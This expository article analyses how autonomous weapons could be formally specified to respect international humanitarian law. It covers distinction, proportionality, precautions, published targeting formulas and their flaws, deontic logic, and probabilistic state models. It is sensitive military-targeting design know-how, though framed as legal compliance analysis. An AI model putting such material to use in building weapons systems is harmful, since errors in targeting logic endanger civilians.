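# Formal specification of environments and actions for weapons that must respect international humanitarian law

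## What the machine would have to check, and the law behind it

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs which weapons the parties to an armed conflict may use, whom and what they may attack, and how much harm to civilians they may accept in doing so. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A formal specification describes a system, and the rules that bind it, in a language exact enough for a computer to evaluate. To keep an autonomous weapon within the law, its designers would need a formal specification of its surroundings and possible actions, and tests that separate the lawful actions from the unlawful ones.

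Governments have debated these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years working on an instrument but left its legal force open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For now, designers have to work from existing law.

### The weapon and the attack

Countries and scholars disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the definition above the "standard view"; the United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. It covers not only robots with artificial intelligence but also landmines and the missile-interception systems that armed forces have used for decades. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad for most regulatory purposes. Narrower definitions exclude too much. The British Ministry of Defence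 used to require that an autonomous system understand "higher-level intent", so it could say that it had no such weapons. The broad definition is more useful here because the rules of attack are the same however sophisticated a weapon's electronics are.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or sound. When the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, the weapon applies force. That person therefore does not know exactly who or what it will strike, or when or where. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, as well as software that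 only advises a human.

The rules that follow apply to attacks. Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so the term covers fire from a gun used only to defend a ship.

Lawyers disagree about how to count attacks when one machine can strike many times. The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object, but says every attack begins when the weapon is activated, because a human can assess nothing after that point. On this reading, a commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. A designer would then have to ensure that the tests give the right answer in every situation the machine could reasonably be expected to meet,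 including unlikely ones.

### What the articles require

Three principles organise the relevant articles of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*: discrimination, humanity and proportionality.

Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 states the general rule, and Articles 50 to 52 define its terms. Under Article 50, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related groups of fighters, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The same article forbids indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, that use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or that use a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.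 Bombarding a town as though several separate military objectives in it were a single target also counts as indiscriminate.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by nature. A hill may meet it by location, a hotel by its use as a billet for troops, and a bridge by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. The hotel becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave, so a correct label can become wrong within hours. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, Article 52 requires a presumption that it is not contributing to military action.

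The principle of humanity forbids suffering or injury that no legitimate military purpose requires. Article 35 applies this to the choice of weapon by prohibiting those "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". It also prohibits methods expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Article 41 applies the principle to the individual enemy. Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat (out of the fight). A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. The protection lasts only as long as he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The ICRC deals with this article under distinction, which is reasonable because the article also concerns who may be attacked.

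Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and also one who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. The second category is difficult for engineers because the natural reading is that poor perception does not excuse an attack on such a person.

The proportionality rule covers people and objects that the attacker is not aiming at. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected incidental death, injury or damage to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The article defines no unit for harm or advantage and no way to convert one into the other. The test uses the harm and advantage the attacker expects before the attack, so the outcome does not settle whether the attack was lawful. The ICRC counts indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, and excludes speculative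 or hypothetical advantage.

Article 57 adds precautions in attack, which apply to all three principles. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it, as it does when people have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, even where the harm would not be excessive. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target may not lawfully be attacked or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians beforehand unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking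 into account both humanitarian and military considerations. In the ICRC's view, the duty to take precautions will sometimes lead to the choice of a different weapon, such as one that lets a person intervene before it strikes.

### Which rules bind countries outside the treaty

Treaties bind only the countries that ratify them. By June 2025, 175 countries had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign it.

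Customary law fills much of the gap. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) explains that a customary rule exists when governments follow a practice in the belief that the law requires, prohibits or allows it. The practice must be virtually uniform, extensive and representative, and it includes military manuals and official statements as well as battlefield conduct. A rule survives frequent violations if other governments condemn them or the violator denies them. Custom also covers civil wars, for which treaties provide much less. Additional Protocol II, the treaty for those conflicts, has 15 substantive articles, compared with more than 80 in Additional Protocol I, the treaty for international conflicts.

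Henckaerts led the project in which the ICRC examined this practice and drew up a numbered list of customary rules. Its Rule 14 restates the proportionality rule almost word for word, and Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that it holds in international and non-international conflicts alike. The ICRC's position paper pairs the other articles with customary rules in the same way:

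| Article of Additional Protocol I | Subject | Customary rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35(2) | Unnecessary suffering | 70 | Humanity |
| 41 | Persons hors de combat | 47 | Humanity, discrimination |
| 48 | Duty to distinguish | 1 and 7 | Discrimination |
| 50(1) and 51(3) | Doubt about a person; direct part in hostilities | 6 | Discrimination |
| 51(4) | Indiscriminate attacks | 11 to 13 | Discrimination |
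| 52 | Military objectives and civilian objects | 8 to 10 | Discrimination |
| 51(5)(b) | Excessive incidental harm | 14 | Proportionality |
| 57 | Precautions in attack | 15 to 21 | All three |

A treaty rule and the customary rule paired with it can differ in content. For cases where it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the ICRC describes a duty to assess whether the indicators are sufficient to warrant an attack, and attributes the outright presumption of civilian status to the Protocol. A programmer has to give the machine a default for doubtful cases, and the lawyers of a country outside the treaty would first have to settle what that default is.

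### The parts of a formal specification

A lift in a three-storey building can show how a specification works. Suppose the lift's computer tracks four facts: the floor (1, 2 or 3), whether the door is open or shut, whether the doorway is clear or blocked, and whether the load is within the limit or over it. A state is one complete set of values for these facts. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, but six cannot occur in a working lift because the door would be shut while the doorway was blocked.

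The lift has five actions: go up one floor, go down one floor, open the door, close the door, and wait. A model gives the next state, T(s, a), for each present state s and action a. If the lift is at floor 1 with the door shut, the doorway clear and the load within the limit, going up changes "floor 1" to "floor 2" and leaves the rest of the state the same. A more realistic model would attach probabilities to the possible next states, since motors stall.

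Predicates are statements about a state or an action that the computer evaluates as true or false, such as Shut(s), Blocked(s) and Overloaded(s). Constraints then use the predicates to rule actions out:

- Permitted(s, up) → Shut(s) ∧ ¬Overloaded(s)
- Permitted(s, close) → ¬Blocked(s)

The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". So the lift may go up only if the door is shut and the load is not over the limit, and it may close the door only if nothing blocks the doorway. A constraint might also limit the results of actions, for example by forbidding any action that leads to a floor that does not exist.

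A specification for a weapon has the same parts but is vastly larger. The state is the machine's description of the world at one moment, including how uncertain that description is, because the machine has no list of who is a combatant. An action is either a complete plan of attack, with a target, means, place, time and conditions for aborting, or the option of not attacking. "This person has surrendered" would be a predicate, and the ban on attacking such a person would be a constraint. Researchers have published formulas of this kind for the rules of attack.

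Most of the lift's constraints test one action by itself, but parts of Article 57 require comparing actions. Suppose striking either of two radar stations would bring a similar advantage, but one stands beside a farmhouse. A strike on that one might pass every test of discrimination and proportionality and still be unlawful, because the other was available. To apply the rule, the machine needs a list of all the options, with a prediction for each.

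### Law, world and program

A specification can go wrong in three ways that people often confuse. The formulas may not match the law, the model may not match the world, or the program may not satisfy the formulas.

Suppose the building code for the lift forbids any movement that endangers a passenger. If a passenger's scarf is caught in the shut door, the constraint for going up is still satisfied, since the door is shut and the load is light, so the formula permits a movement that the building code forbids. The model can also fail to match the world. If the doorway sensor is a beam of light at knee height and a dog's lead hangs across the opening at waist height, the computer records a clear doorway when the doorway is not clear. Finally, even if the formulas and the sensor are both good, the program is at fault if it reads the door sensor, spends half a second on another task and then starts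 the motor on the old reading.

The same three faults can arise with surrender, where the stakes are higher. First, a formula might define surrender as a white flag or raised hands. The ICRC points out that there is no single legally agreed method of surrendering, and that some countries take a white flag as surrender while others take it only as a wish to talk, so the formula would miss some people whom Article 41 protects. Second, even a perfect definition depends on sensor data. In the ICRC's example, a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands may look to a machine much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Third, a program might reuse a result from when it first picked the target, even though the formula called for a fresh check immediately before firing, and so miss that the soldier had surrendered in between.

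The three questions need different evidence. Lawyers have to compare the formulas with the law. Testers have to compare the model with real sensors and real surroundings. Only the question about the program can be settled by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't answer the other two questions. If its definition of surrender is wrong, a verified program can still shoot soldiers who are surrendering.

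The ICRC makes a similar distinction when it lists what a weapon's performance depends on: whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile calls for, and how reliably the software triggers the strike. It also lists the accuracy of the strike itself, which in the lift example belongs to the model, because the model has to predict what each action leads to.

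### Who has to comply

The law places its duties on people. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC concludes that although machines may carry out some technical tasks, human beings must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. It also holds that fitting a weapon with a self-deactivation mechanism or a clever fuse does not fulfil the duty to take precautions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) derives three conditions from the existing rules: users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, keep its operation within the rules on the conduct of hostilities, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. A formal check could help users meet all three conditions, but the legal duty would remain with people.

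Experts disagree about whether the rules can be encoded in a machine at all. The ICRC holds that judgements about a person's status depend on context in ways that no formula in a target profile can capture. Others hold that engineers can encode the rules for limited tasks, such as shooting down missiles where no civilians are present. Boulanin and colleagues describe an underlying legal disagreement. Some read IHL as a law about effects, which allows any division of labour between people and machines if the results are lawful, while others think it also requires humans to make the evaluations themselves.

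## Turning the rules of attack into formulas

Few researchers have tried to write the rules of attack as formulas that a computer could run. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, presented at a workshop in May 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed formulas for three of the duties in Article 57. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) then rewrote the formulas in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* and fitted them into the outline of a complete targeting program.

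The three researchers were answering the common claim that no machine could ever apply discrimination, proportionality or precautions. They set out the inputs for each legal test and how those inputs determine the result, but leave open whether engineers can supply them.

### The targeting cycle

They start from the targeting cycle, the process NATO and United States commanders use to decide what to attack and how. Lawyers attached legal tests to its steps long ago.

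| Step | What the commander does | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal analysis | Studies the aims that higher command has set | None |
| Target analysis | Identifies possible targets | Discrimination; the least dangerous of several similar targets |
| Capability analysis | Compares weapons and ways of delivering them | Proportionality; minimising incidental harm; unlawful weapons |
| Capability assignment | Matches a weapon to a target and gives the order | Earlier tests again, in more detail; warnings |
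| Execution | Carries out the attack, up to the moment when nobody can recall it | Earlier tests again; cancelling if the facts have changed |
| Assessment | Checks and records the effects | Preventing and punishing violations |

Military advantage (MA) and incidental harm (IH) recur throughout the cycle. Unlike a human commander, a program has to express both as numbers so that it can compare them.

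The assessment step requires that someone be able to explain afterwards why an attack went ahead, so the proposed design makes the legal tests explicit rules that a person can read. It allows less transparent methods, such as neural networks, for recognising objects and predicting effects. This mixture distinguishes the design from Arkin's earlier ethical governor, a rule-based component for vetoing a robot's fire.

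### The pipeline

The program does not copy the six steps. It first prepares data and then applies the tests, in this order:

1. It lists the available actions, which the papers call "decisions". Each combines a target, a weapon, ammunition and a method of delivery.
2. It removes actions aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining action, with a probability for each result.
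4. It scores every result on two values: MA, and a value called Civ, which stands for the lives, health and property of civilians. Civ falls as incidental harm rises.
5. It averages the scores of each action's results, weighting each by its probability.
6. It applies five tests: Article 57(3), proportionality, minimising harm, treaty limits on weapons, and the commander's own goals.
7. It ranks the actions that pass all five by military advantage. If none passes, there is no attack.

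The averaging step calculates an expected value, leaving out results whose probability falls below a threshold for a "reasonable chance". For an action d in a state s, the expected score on a value v is the sum of p(r | s, d) × v(r) over the remaining results r, where p(r | s, d) is the probability of r if the machine takes action d in state s.

That threshold can leave rare disasters out of the calculation. Suppose a strike near a fuel store has a 98% chance of causing 1 unit of harm and a 2% chance of setting off an explosion that causes 200. The expected harm is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.98, but if the program ignores results with a probability below 5%, it computes 0.98. With an advantage of 3 and an excess limit of 1, the strike then passes a proportionality test that it would fail if the program counted the explosion.

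Most of the pipeline's early steps exist only as assumptions. Zurek and colleagues assume that someone can build the generator of actions, take the filter for unlawful targets as "granted", and leave open how to represent a result. For the scores, they suggest either an explicit formula, based on factors such as the weapon's parameters and the number of civilians nearby, or a statistical model trained on results that people have scored by hand. They build neither, although the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a companion model for weighing harm against advantage. They say the main difficulty is the scoring, not the tests that follow it.

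Users can also adopt only part of the framework. A commander might choose the target personally and leave a drone to minimise the harm, which requires only the harm-minimisation module. The commander remains legally responsible either way.

*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi, Kwik and colleagues, 2022) reports a formal model and an experimental verification of a system of this kind. The 2023 article refers to experiments on only some of its tests and leaves experiments on the scoring functions to future work. The case for the formulas therefore rests mainly on their agreement with the law, which anyone can check by hand.

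### Similar advantage

Take four possible attacks, with invented scores:

| Action | MA | IH | IH/MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: radar station beside a farmhouse, large munition | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| B: the same station, small munition | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C: radar station in an open field, small munition | 7.9 | 1 | 0.13 |
| D: lorry outside a clinic | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |

Article 57(3) requires choosing the least dangerous of several objectives that offer a "similar military advantage". Objectives B and C offer almost the same advantage and C is less dangerous, so the rule should exclude B.

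The 2022 formula reads: if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x; otherwise select y. It correctly selects C over B. But the "otherwise" clause also makes it select between A and D, which do not offer similar advantages, so Article 57(3) does not apply to that choice. If A is x and D is y, the formula selects D, which has less advantage and no less harm. If the order is reversed, it selects A. Deleting "otherwise select y" removes the fault.

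The 2023 version has no such clause. An action passes if no other action has the same MA and a higher Civ. But this version replaces ≈ with =, and two expected values calculated from many probabilities will almost never be exactly equal, so the formula would rarely reject anything. In the example, 8 is not equal to 7.9, so B passes, and the machine may strike the station beside the farmhouse even though it had a nearly equivalent target in an open field.

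The obvious repair is to treat two advantages as similar if they differ by less than some tolerance, say 1. Someone then has to justify that number as an interpretation of "similar". A tolerance can also make the result depend on how the program compares the targets. Consider three targets with advantages of 5, 5.8 and 6.6 and harms of 1, 2 and 3. The first rules out the second, because their advantages are similar and the first causes less harm. The second rules out the third for the same reason, but the advantages of the first and third are not similar. If the program compares all three at once, only the first remains an option. If it deletes the second before comparing the other two, both remain. The article does not settle which procedure is right, so a designer and a lawyer would have to decide.

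### Proportionality and the monotonicity test

Kwik and colleagues write the proportionality rule as IH/MA ≤ k, where k is the excess limit (p in their notation). With k = 1, the attacks on the radar stations in the table satisfy the rule and the attack on the lorry does not. The value of k is debatable, but the formula has the right form.

The 2023 article prints a different test, under which an action passes if MA ≤ k × Civ. If Civ is 10 and k is 1, an attack with an advantage of 6 passes, but an attack with an advantage of 12 and the same danger to civilians fails. This is backwards, because Article 51 prohibits harm that is excessive in relation to the advantage, and the same harm cannot become more excessive when the advantage grows.

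This appears to be a slip rather than a legal theory. The article's prose correctly describes the rule as a limit on harm relative to advantage, and its formula for minimising harm multiplies MA by Civ, which treats both as good.

A simple check would have caught it. A proportionality test should be monotonic, which means two things:

- If an attack passes, an attack with more advantage and the same harm also passes.
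- If an attack passes, an attack with less harm and the same advantage also passes.

The printed formula meets the condition on harm but not the one on advantage. Reversing the inequality to MA ≥ k × Civ does not fix it. An attack with an advantage of 12 would then pass when Civ is 10 and fail when Civ is 20, so making the attack safer for civilians would make it unlawful.

The correct version follows from the 2022 formula, IH ≤ k × MA. The article describes Civ as inversely proportional to harm, so let Civ = 100/IH. Substituting this into the formula gives MA × Civ ≥ 100/k. With Civ = 10 and k = 1, the product must be at least 100, so an advantage of 6 fails (60) and an advantage of 12 passes (120).

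Programmers can run the monotonicity test automatically on thousands of pairs of attacks, or ask a theorem prover to look for a counterexample. They do not need to agree on k first, so the test takes less effort than most checks on legal formulas. But it is weak, because a formula that accepts every attack passes it, and so does one with an absurdly high k.

It would also miss a fault in how the framework averages. Suppose an attack has an even chance of causing 1 or 99 units of harm, an average of 50. With Civ = 100/IH, the two results score 100 and about 1, which average about 50.5, the same score as an attack certain to cause about 2 units of harm. Averaging the scores therefore makes a serious risk to civilians look small. The program should average the harm first and then convert it to a score.

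"Inversely proportional" may be meant loosely, with a score such as Civ = 100 − IH. Averaging then works, but MA × Civ no longer reflects the ratio of advantage to harm. Action A in the table would score 12 × 94 = 1,128 and C would score 7.9 × 99, or about 782, so the formula for minimising harm would select A, which causes six times as much harm as C.

### Minimising harm

An attack can be proportionate and still breach the separate duty in Article 57 to minimise incidental harm as far as feasible. Kwik and colleagues express this duty as a rule to select the action with the lowest ratio of incidental harm to military advantage (IH/MA). The rule in the 2023 article is to select the action with the highest MA × Civ, which gives the same result if Civ is a true inverse of IH.

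Using a ratio is sensible because a commander need not accept a precaution that sacrifices too much of the advantage, so the formula has to account for advantage somehow. But the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage can be the more harmful one. Suppose a small munition against a supply depot would bring an advantage of 8 and cause 4 units of harm, a ratio of 0.50, while a large one would bring 15 and cause 7, a ratio of about 0.47. The formula selects the large one. If the operation only requires closing the depot for a day, and the small munition would do that, civilians suffer 3 extra units of harm for advantage the operation didn't need.

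The ratio can also forbid lawful attacks. In the table, C has the lowest ratio, so A fails the test only because C is an option. But A and C are attacks on different stations with quite different advantages, and Article 57(3) requires attackers to choose between targets only when the advantages are similar. If no less harmful method would achieve about as much against the station beside the farmhouse, the option of attacking the other station does not make A unlawful.

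The ratio is also undefined for not attacking, where harm and advantage are both zero and the division is 0/0. Two attacks that endanger no civilians both have a ratio of 0, so neither is lower and the 2022 formula selects nothing. Kwik and colleagues partly avoid these problems by letting a weapon skip the test in an area without civilians. Writing the proportionality test as IH ≤ k × MA removes the division. Not attacking then passes, since 0 ≤ 0, and any attack that causes harm for no advantage fails.

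Multiplying out does not fix the minimisation test, and minimising harm alone would always select not attacking. A better candidate uses the commander's goals, which the framework already includes as minimum scores. The program would choose the least harmful of the otherwise lawful actions that reach the minimum advantage, and would not attack if none did. For the depot, a minimum of 8 selects the small munition. But a commander could force the choice of the large munition by setting the minimum at 9, so lawyers would need to examine the goal as closely as the formula.

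### Combining the tests

The method in the 2023 article runs five tests in parallel and keeps the actions that pass all of them. One of the five, which covers the commander's goals, is not a legal test. The method has no formula for the duty to warn civilians.

Only the action with the best ratio can pass the minimisation test, so unless there is a tie, the final ranking has at most one action to rank. Worse, if a treaty bans the small munition, B and C fail the treaty test, and A fails the minimisation test because C has a better ratio. The program then finds no lawful attack, although A may well be lawful. This mistake hurts nobody, but users may be tempted to loosen or bypass the checks if the program often refuses lawful attacks. Applying the absolute prohibitions first, and comparing only the actions that pass them, would solve the problem.

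Order matters for precautions as well. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the assessment of proportionality. The order makes a difference because precautions can add actions to the list of options as well as remove them. One such addition is waiting until the family in the farmhouse has left for market. A program that draws up its list once and then filters it can't select waiting unless the generator included it. Zurek and colleagues intend the program to run continuously, which helps only if the generator keeps producing such alternatives.

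The article writes each test in the form "if the condition holds, the action passes". Strictly, this does not make an action fail when the condition does not hold. The lift constraints in the previous section had the opposite form, since the lift may move only if the door is shut. A filter needs both directions, so a programmer who wants to prove anything about the program has to write each test with "if and only if".

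All these formulas rely on some definition of a single attack. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* describes four definitions that Kwik has collected: each shot, all shots at one target, bursts at a small group, or all shots at targets with a shared characteristic. In Kwik's example, a commander has launched 13 attacks if one counts shots and 8 if one counts targets.

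Treating several strikes as one attack can reverse the result. Suppose a drone attacks three positions with advantages of 10, 1 and 1 and harms of 4, 2 and 2. With k = 1, the attack on the first position passes and the other two fail. If the designer treats them as one attack, the total advantage is 12 and the total harm is 8, so everything passes, because the large advantage at the first position offsets the excessive harm at the other two. The Protocol's ban on treating separate objectives in a town as a single target addresses a similar abuse, but it does not define what a programmer should count as one attack in every case.

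### Rules and standards

Some of these faults are algebraic errors, while others arise because legal provisions differ in kind. Legal theorists distinguish rules, which attach a result to definite conditions, from standards, which require whoever applies them to make a judgement. For example, a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard.

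Treaty bans on particular weapons come closest to rules. In the 2023 article, an action passes if none of its parameters is on a forbidden list, but the list also needs to include combinations of parameters. For example, Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military objectives within a concentration of civilians. Incendiary weapons, delivery by air and targets in towns are involved, but none of these is forbidden on its own. If the list includes the combination, a computer can apply the ban exactly, provided that it can recognise a concentration of civilians.

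"Excessive" is a standard. Zurek and colleagues give the example of an enemy high command meeting in a hotel where civilians are staying. Reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack, and the law accepts either decision as long as the judgement is not unreasonable. All of them would agree that 5 civilian deaths are better than 10, but few could say whether the death of a health worker is graver than that of a farmer, or by how much.

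A single value of k reduces this range of acceptable answers to one line. A designer could instead set two limits: a lower one, below which practically every reasonable commander would accept the harm, and a higher one, above which none would. Action A's ratio of 0.5 falls between limits of 0.2 and 2. A system that advises a person could leave such a case to that person. An autonomous weapon can't do this, so a cautious designer would program it not to attack, which is stricter than the law requires. Maathuis (2026) takes another formal approach, using experts' rules and 54 combinations of circumstances to model proportionality.

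"Feasible" is also a standard, and it depends on equipment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* lists the available information, the time for verification and the technical means among the factors that decide what is feasible. A program could represent this as the set of precautions available in the current state. If there are ten minutes to spare and a second drone is overhead, the set includes another look at the target. Völkerrechtsblog cites a report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia under which commanders must ensure that available technical means are used to identify targets. On that view, the set should include more than what the weapon can do by itself, and a force that had better sensors elsewhere is not excused because the weapon was poorly equipped.

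A provision with definite conditions can still be hard to apply. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, names three obstacles for machines that have to follow rules: the rules are of different kinds, the meanings of their words vary, and applying them demands "global reasoning". The hotel example shows why global reasoning is hard. Whether the hotel is a military objective depends on who is staying there, what they are doing and whether they have left, and no short list of facts is sure to settle the question.

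Developers meet this problem early. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) lists the difficulty of translating IHL into concrete specifications as a risk for developers, many of whom lack legal expertise, and warns that it can lead to non-compliant features. A lawyer who sees only the finished weapon may not notice that someone has already decided what "similar" means.

### Exceptions and loss of protection

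Many provisions in the law of attack have exceptions, and some of the exceptions have exceptions. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is a notation for reasoning about such provisions. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O(p) means "p is obligatory". An act is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, F(p) = O(¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden, P(p) = ¬F(p).

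Take a farmer who fires a mortar at soldiers. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A programmer might write:

- Civilian(x) → F(attack x)
- Civilian(x) ∧ Participating(x) → P(attack x)

The farmer satisfies both conditions, so attacking him is both forbidden and permitted. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive permission to attack anyone.

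One repair is to write the exception into the prohibition: Civilian(x) ∧ ¬Participating(x) → F(attack x). This is fine for a single exception, but the farmer's situation can change again. If return fire knocks him unconscious, he is hors de combat and Article 41 protects him. If he wakes and reaches for the mortar, he loses that protection. Defeasible logic, in which stronger rules override weaker ones, keeps such a series readable:

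1. Attacking a civilian is forbidden.
2. Direct participation in hostilities cancels rule 1 while it lasts.
3. Attacking a person who is hors de combat is forbidden, even if rule 2 applies.
4. A hostile act or an attempt to escape cancels rule 3.

Rules 2 and 4 are designed to cancel a prohibition without granting a permission. A farmer who is firing a mortar from a crowded market has lost his own protection, but the people around him keep theirs, and an attack on him must still pass the tests of proportionality and precautions. The programmer's second formula was therefore wrong, because it implied that the attack was permitted.

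Missing information is more dangerous, because many rule-based programs treat a statement as false if they cannot establish that it is true. This convention is safe for "this civilian is participating in hostilities", since the machine treats the person as protected, but for "this person is hors de combat" it lets the machine attack someone whose surrender it has failed to recognise. A designer therefore has to choose the default for each predicate separately instead of relying on the programming language's built-in one.

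Duties that arise when something has gone wrong also need special treatment. An attacker must not attack a school, and must suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is a school. The simplest deontic logic defines duties by what happens in a world where everyone complies with every duty. Nobody is attacking the school in that world, so there is no attack to suspend. Logicians therefore use conditional obligations, such as O(suspend | attack under way), which state what is required in a situation that should not have arisen.

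Zurek and colleagues leave out reasoning with arguments for and against a conclusion, one way of handling exceptions. They say that the tests take place before an attack and follow a fixed structure, so plain formulas are enough and run faster. That may be true of the five tests, but the farmer's status has to be settled before any of them runs, in a filter for unlawful targets that the framework assumes is already in place.

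## Describing the environment

The machine can apply the rules for the farmer with the mortar only if the state includes whether he is firing, lying unconscious or reaching for the weapon again. No formula can use a fact that the state leaves out.

### What the state must contain

Each legal test needs its own facts, and many of them cannot come from the weapon's own sensors.

| Rule | Facts needed | Possible sources |
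|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities | Each person's position, membership of a force and present conduct | Cameras and other sensors; soldiers nearby |
| Spare people who are hors de combat | Signs of surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness | Close observation until the moment of firing |
| Attack only military objectives | Each object's type, present users and present use | Target database; recent imagery; informants |
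| Spare hospitals and other specially protected sites | Outline and function of each site; warnings already given | No-strike list; the organisations that run the sites; public maps |
| Avoid excessive incidental harm | Number of civilians in and near each place, by hour | Timetables; census figures; long observation |
| Take feasible precautions | Positions of friendly forces; other sensors and weapons within reach; time to spare | Command network |
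| Verify the target | Age and origin of every item above | A date and source on each record |

A no-strike list is a register of places that a force has told its members not to attack. The tests require more than a place's name and coordinates. Under Additional Protocol I, a hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts that harm the attacking side, and only after the attacking side has given a warning that goes unheeded. The environment state therefore also needs to include what people are doing at the hospital and whether anyone has warned them.

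The table includes friendly forces because their safety affects which precautions are feasible. Their positions also matter once shooting starts, since a commander who hears that a hospital is under fire has to know who is firing.

The last row applies to all the others. "Barracks, from a satellite image seven years ago" and "barracks, from a patrol this morning" have the same label but should be trusted very differently. Origin also matters because two records derived from the same photograph are a single piece of evidence. A civilian count of zero should mean that somebody looked and found none. If nobody looked, the field should stay blank, and the proportionality test should not run.

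### Probabilities over possible states

The machine can rarely determine which state it is in, so designers usually have it keep a belief state, which is a list of possible states with a probability for each.

Suppose a building is a barracks with probability 0.6 and a school with probability 0.4. The barracks would contain no civilians and the school would contain 100 children, so the expected number of civilians is 40. A program that stores "probably a barracks" and "about 40 civilians" as separate facts might weigh 40 civilians against the advantage of destroying a barracks. That situation cannot occur, because the building is either a barracks with no civilians or a school with 100 children. Attaching probabilities to whole states avoids this error, because each state records both the type of building and the number of civilians in it.

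The same applies to errors with a common cause. If each of two buildings on an old base has a 10% chance of having become civilian, and the chances are independent, the probability that both have changed is 1%. If the likely cause of any change is that the army left the whole base at once, the probability is close to 10%. A program that assumes independence will then greatly underestimate the chance that all its information about the base is out of date.

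### How status changes with time

A school that troops take over, or a hotel they use as a billet, can change status and later change back. A model can represent this with a probability of change. Suppose that each month a barracks has a 2% chance of becoming a school, and a school has a 1% chance of becoming a barracks. If a survey establishes beyond doubt that a building is a barracks, the probability that it is a barracks one month later is 0.98. After two months it is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9606, where the second product covers a building that changed and then changed back. If nobody checks again, the probability falls to about 0.80 after a year and 0.38 after seven years, but an ordinary database still labels the building a barracks.

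Old certainty also distorts the use of new evidence. Suppose a drone now photographs a playground in the yard, and such markings appear at 70% of schools and 1% of barracks. Starting from 0.38, the probability of a barracks becomes

0.38 × 0.01 / (0.38 × 0.01 + 0.62 × 0.70) ≈ 0.009.

If the machine still gave the old survey a probability of 0.999, the same photograph would reduce it only to about 0.93. If it had stored the survey as a certainty, no photograph could have changed that probability.

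Designers would struggle to find the right monthly rates. When war breaks out, soldiers leave barracks whose location the enemy knows, and displaced families move into schools, so peacetime rates are probably too low.

An expiry period for each kind of fact is cruder but easier to check. A finding that nobody is surrendering might expire after a second, and a report of troops in a hotel after six hours. The constraint is then:

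- Permitted(s, attack x) → every fact that the tests on x use is within its expiry period

When a "barracks" label expires, the machine should stop treating the building as a target. But a label that protects a site, such as "hospital", should stay in force after its expiry date until someone establishes that the site's status has changed. A programmer who simply deletes expired records would remove hospitals from the no-strike list without anyone having checked whether their status had changed.

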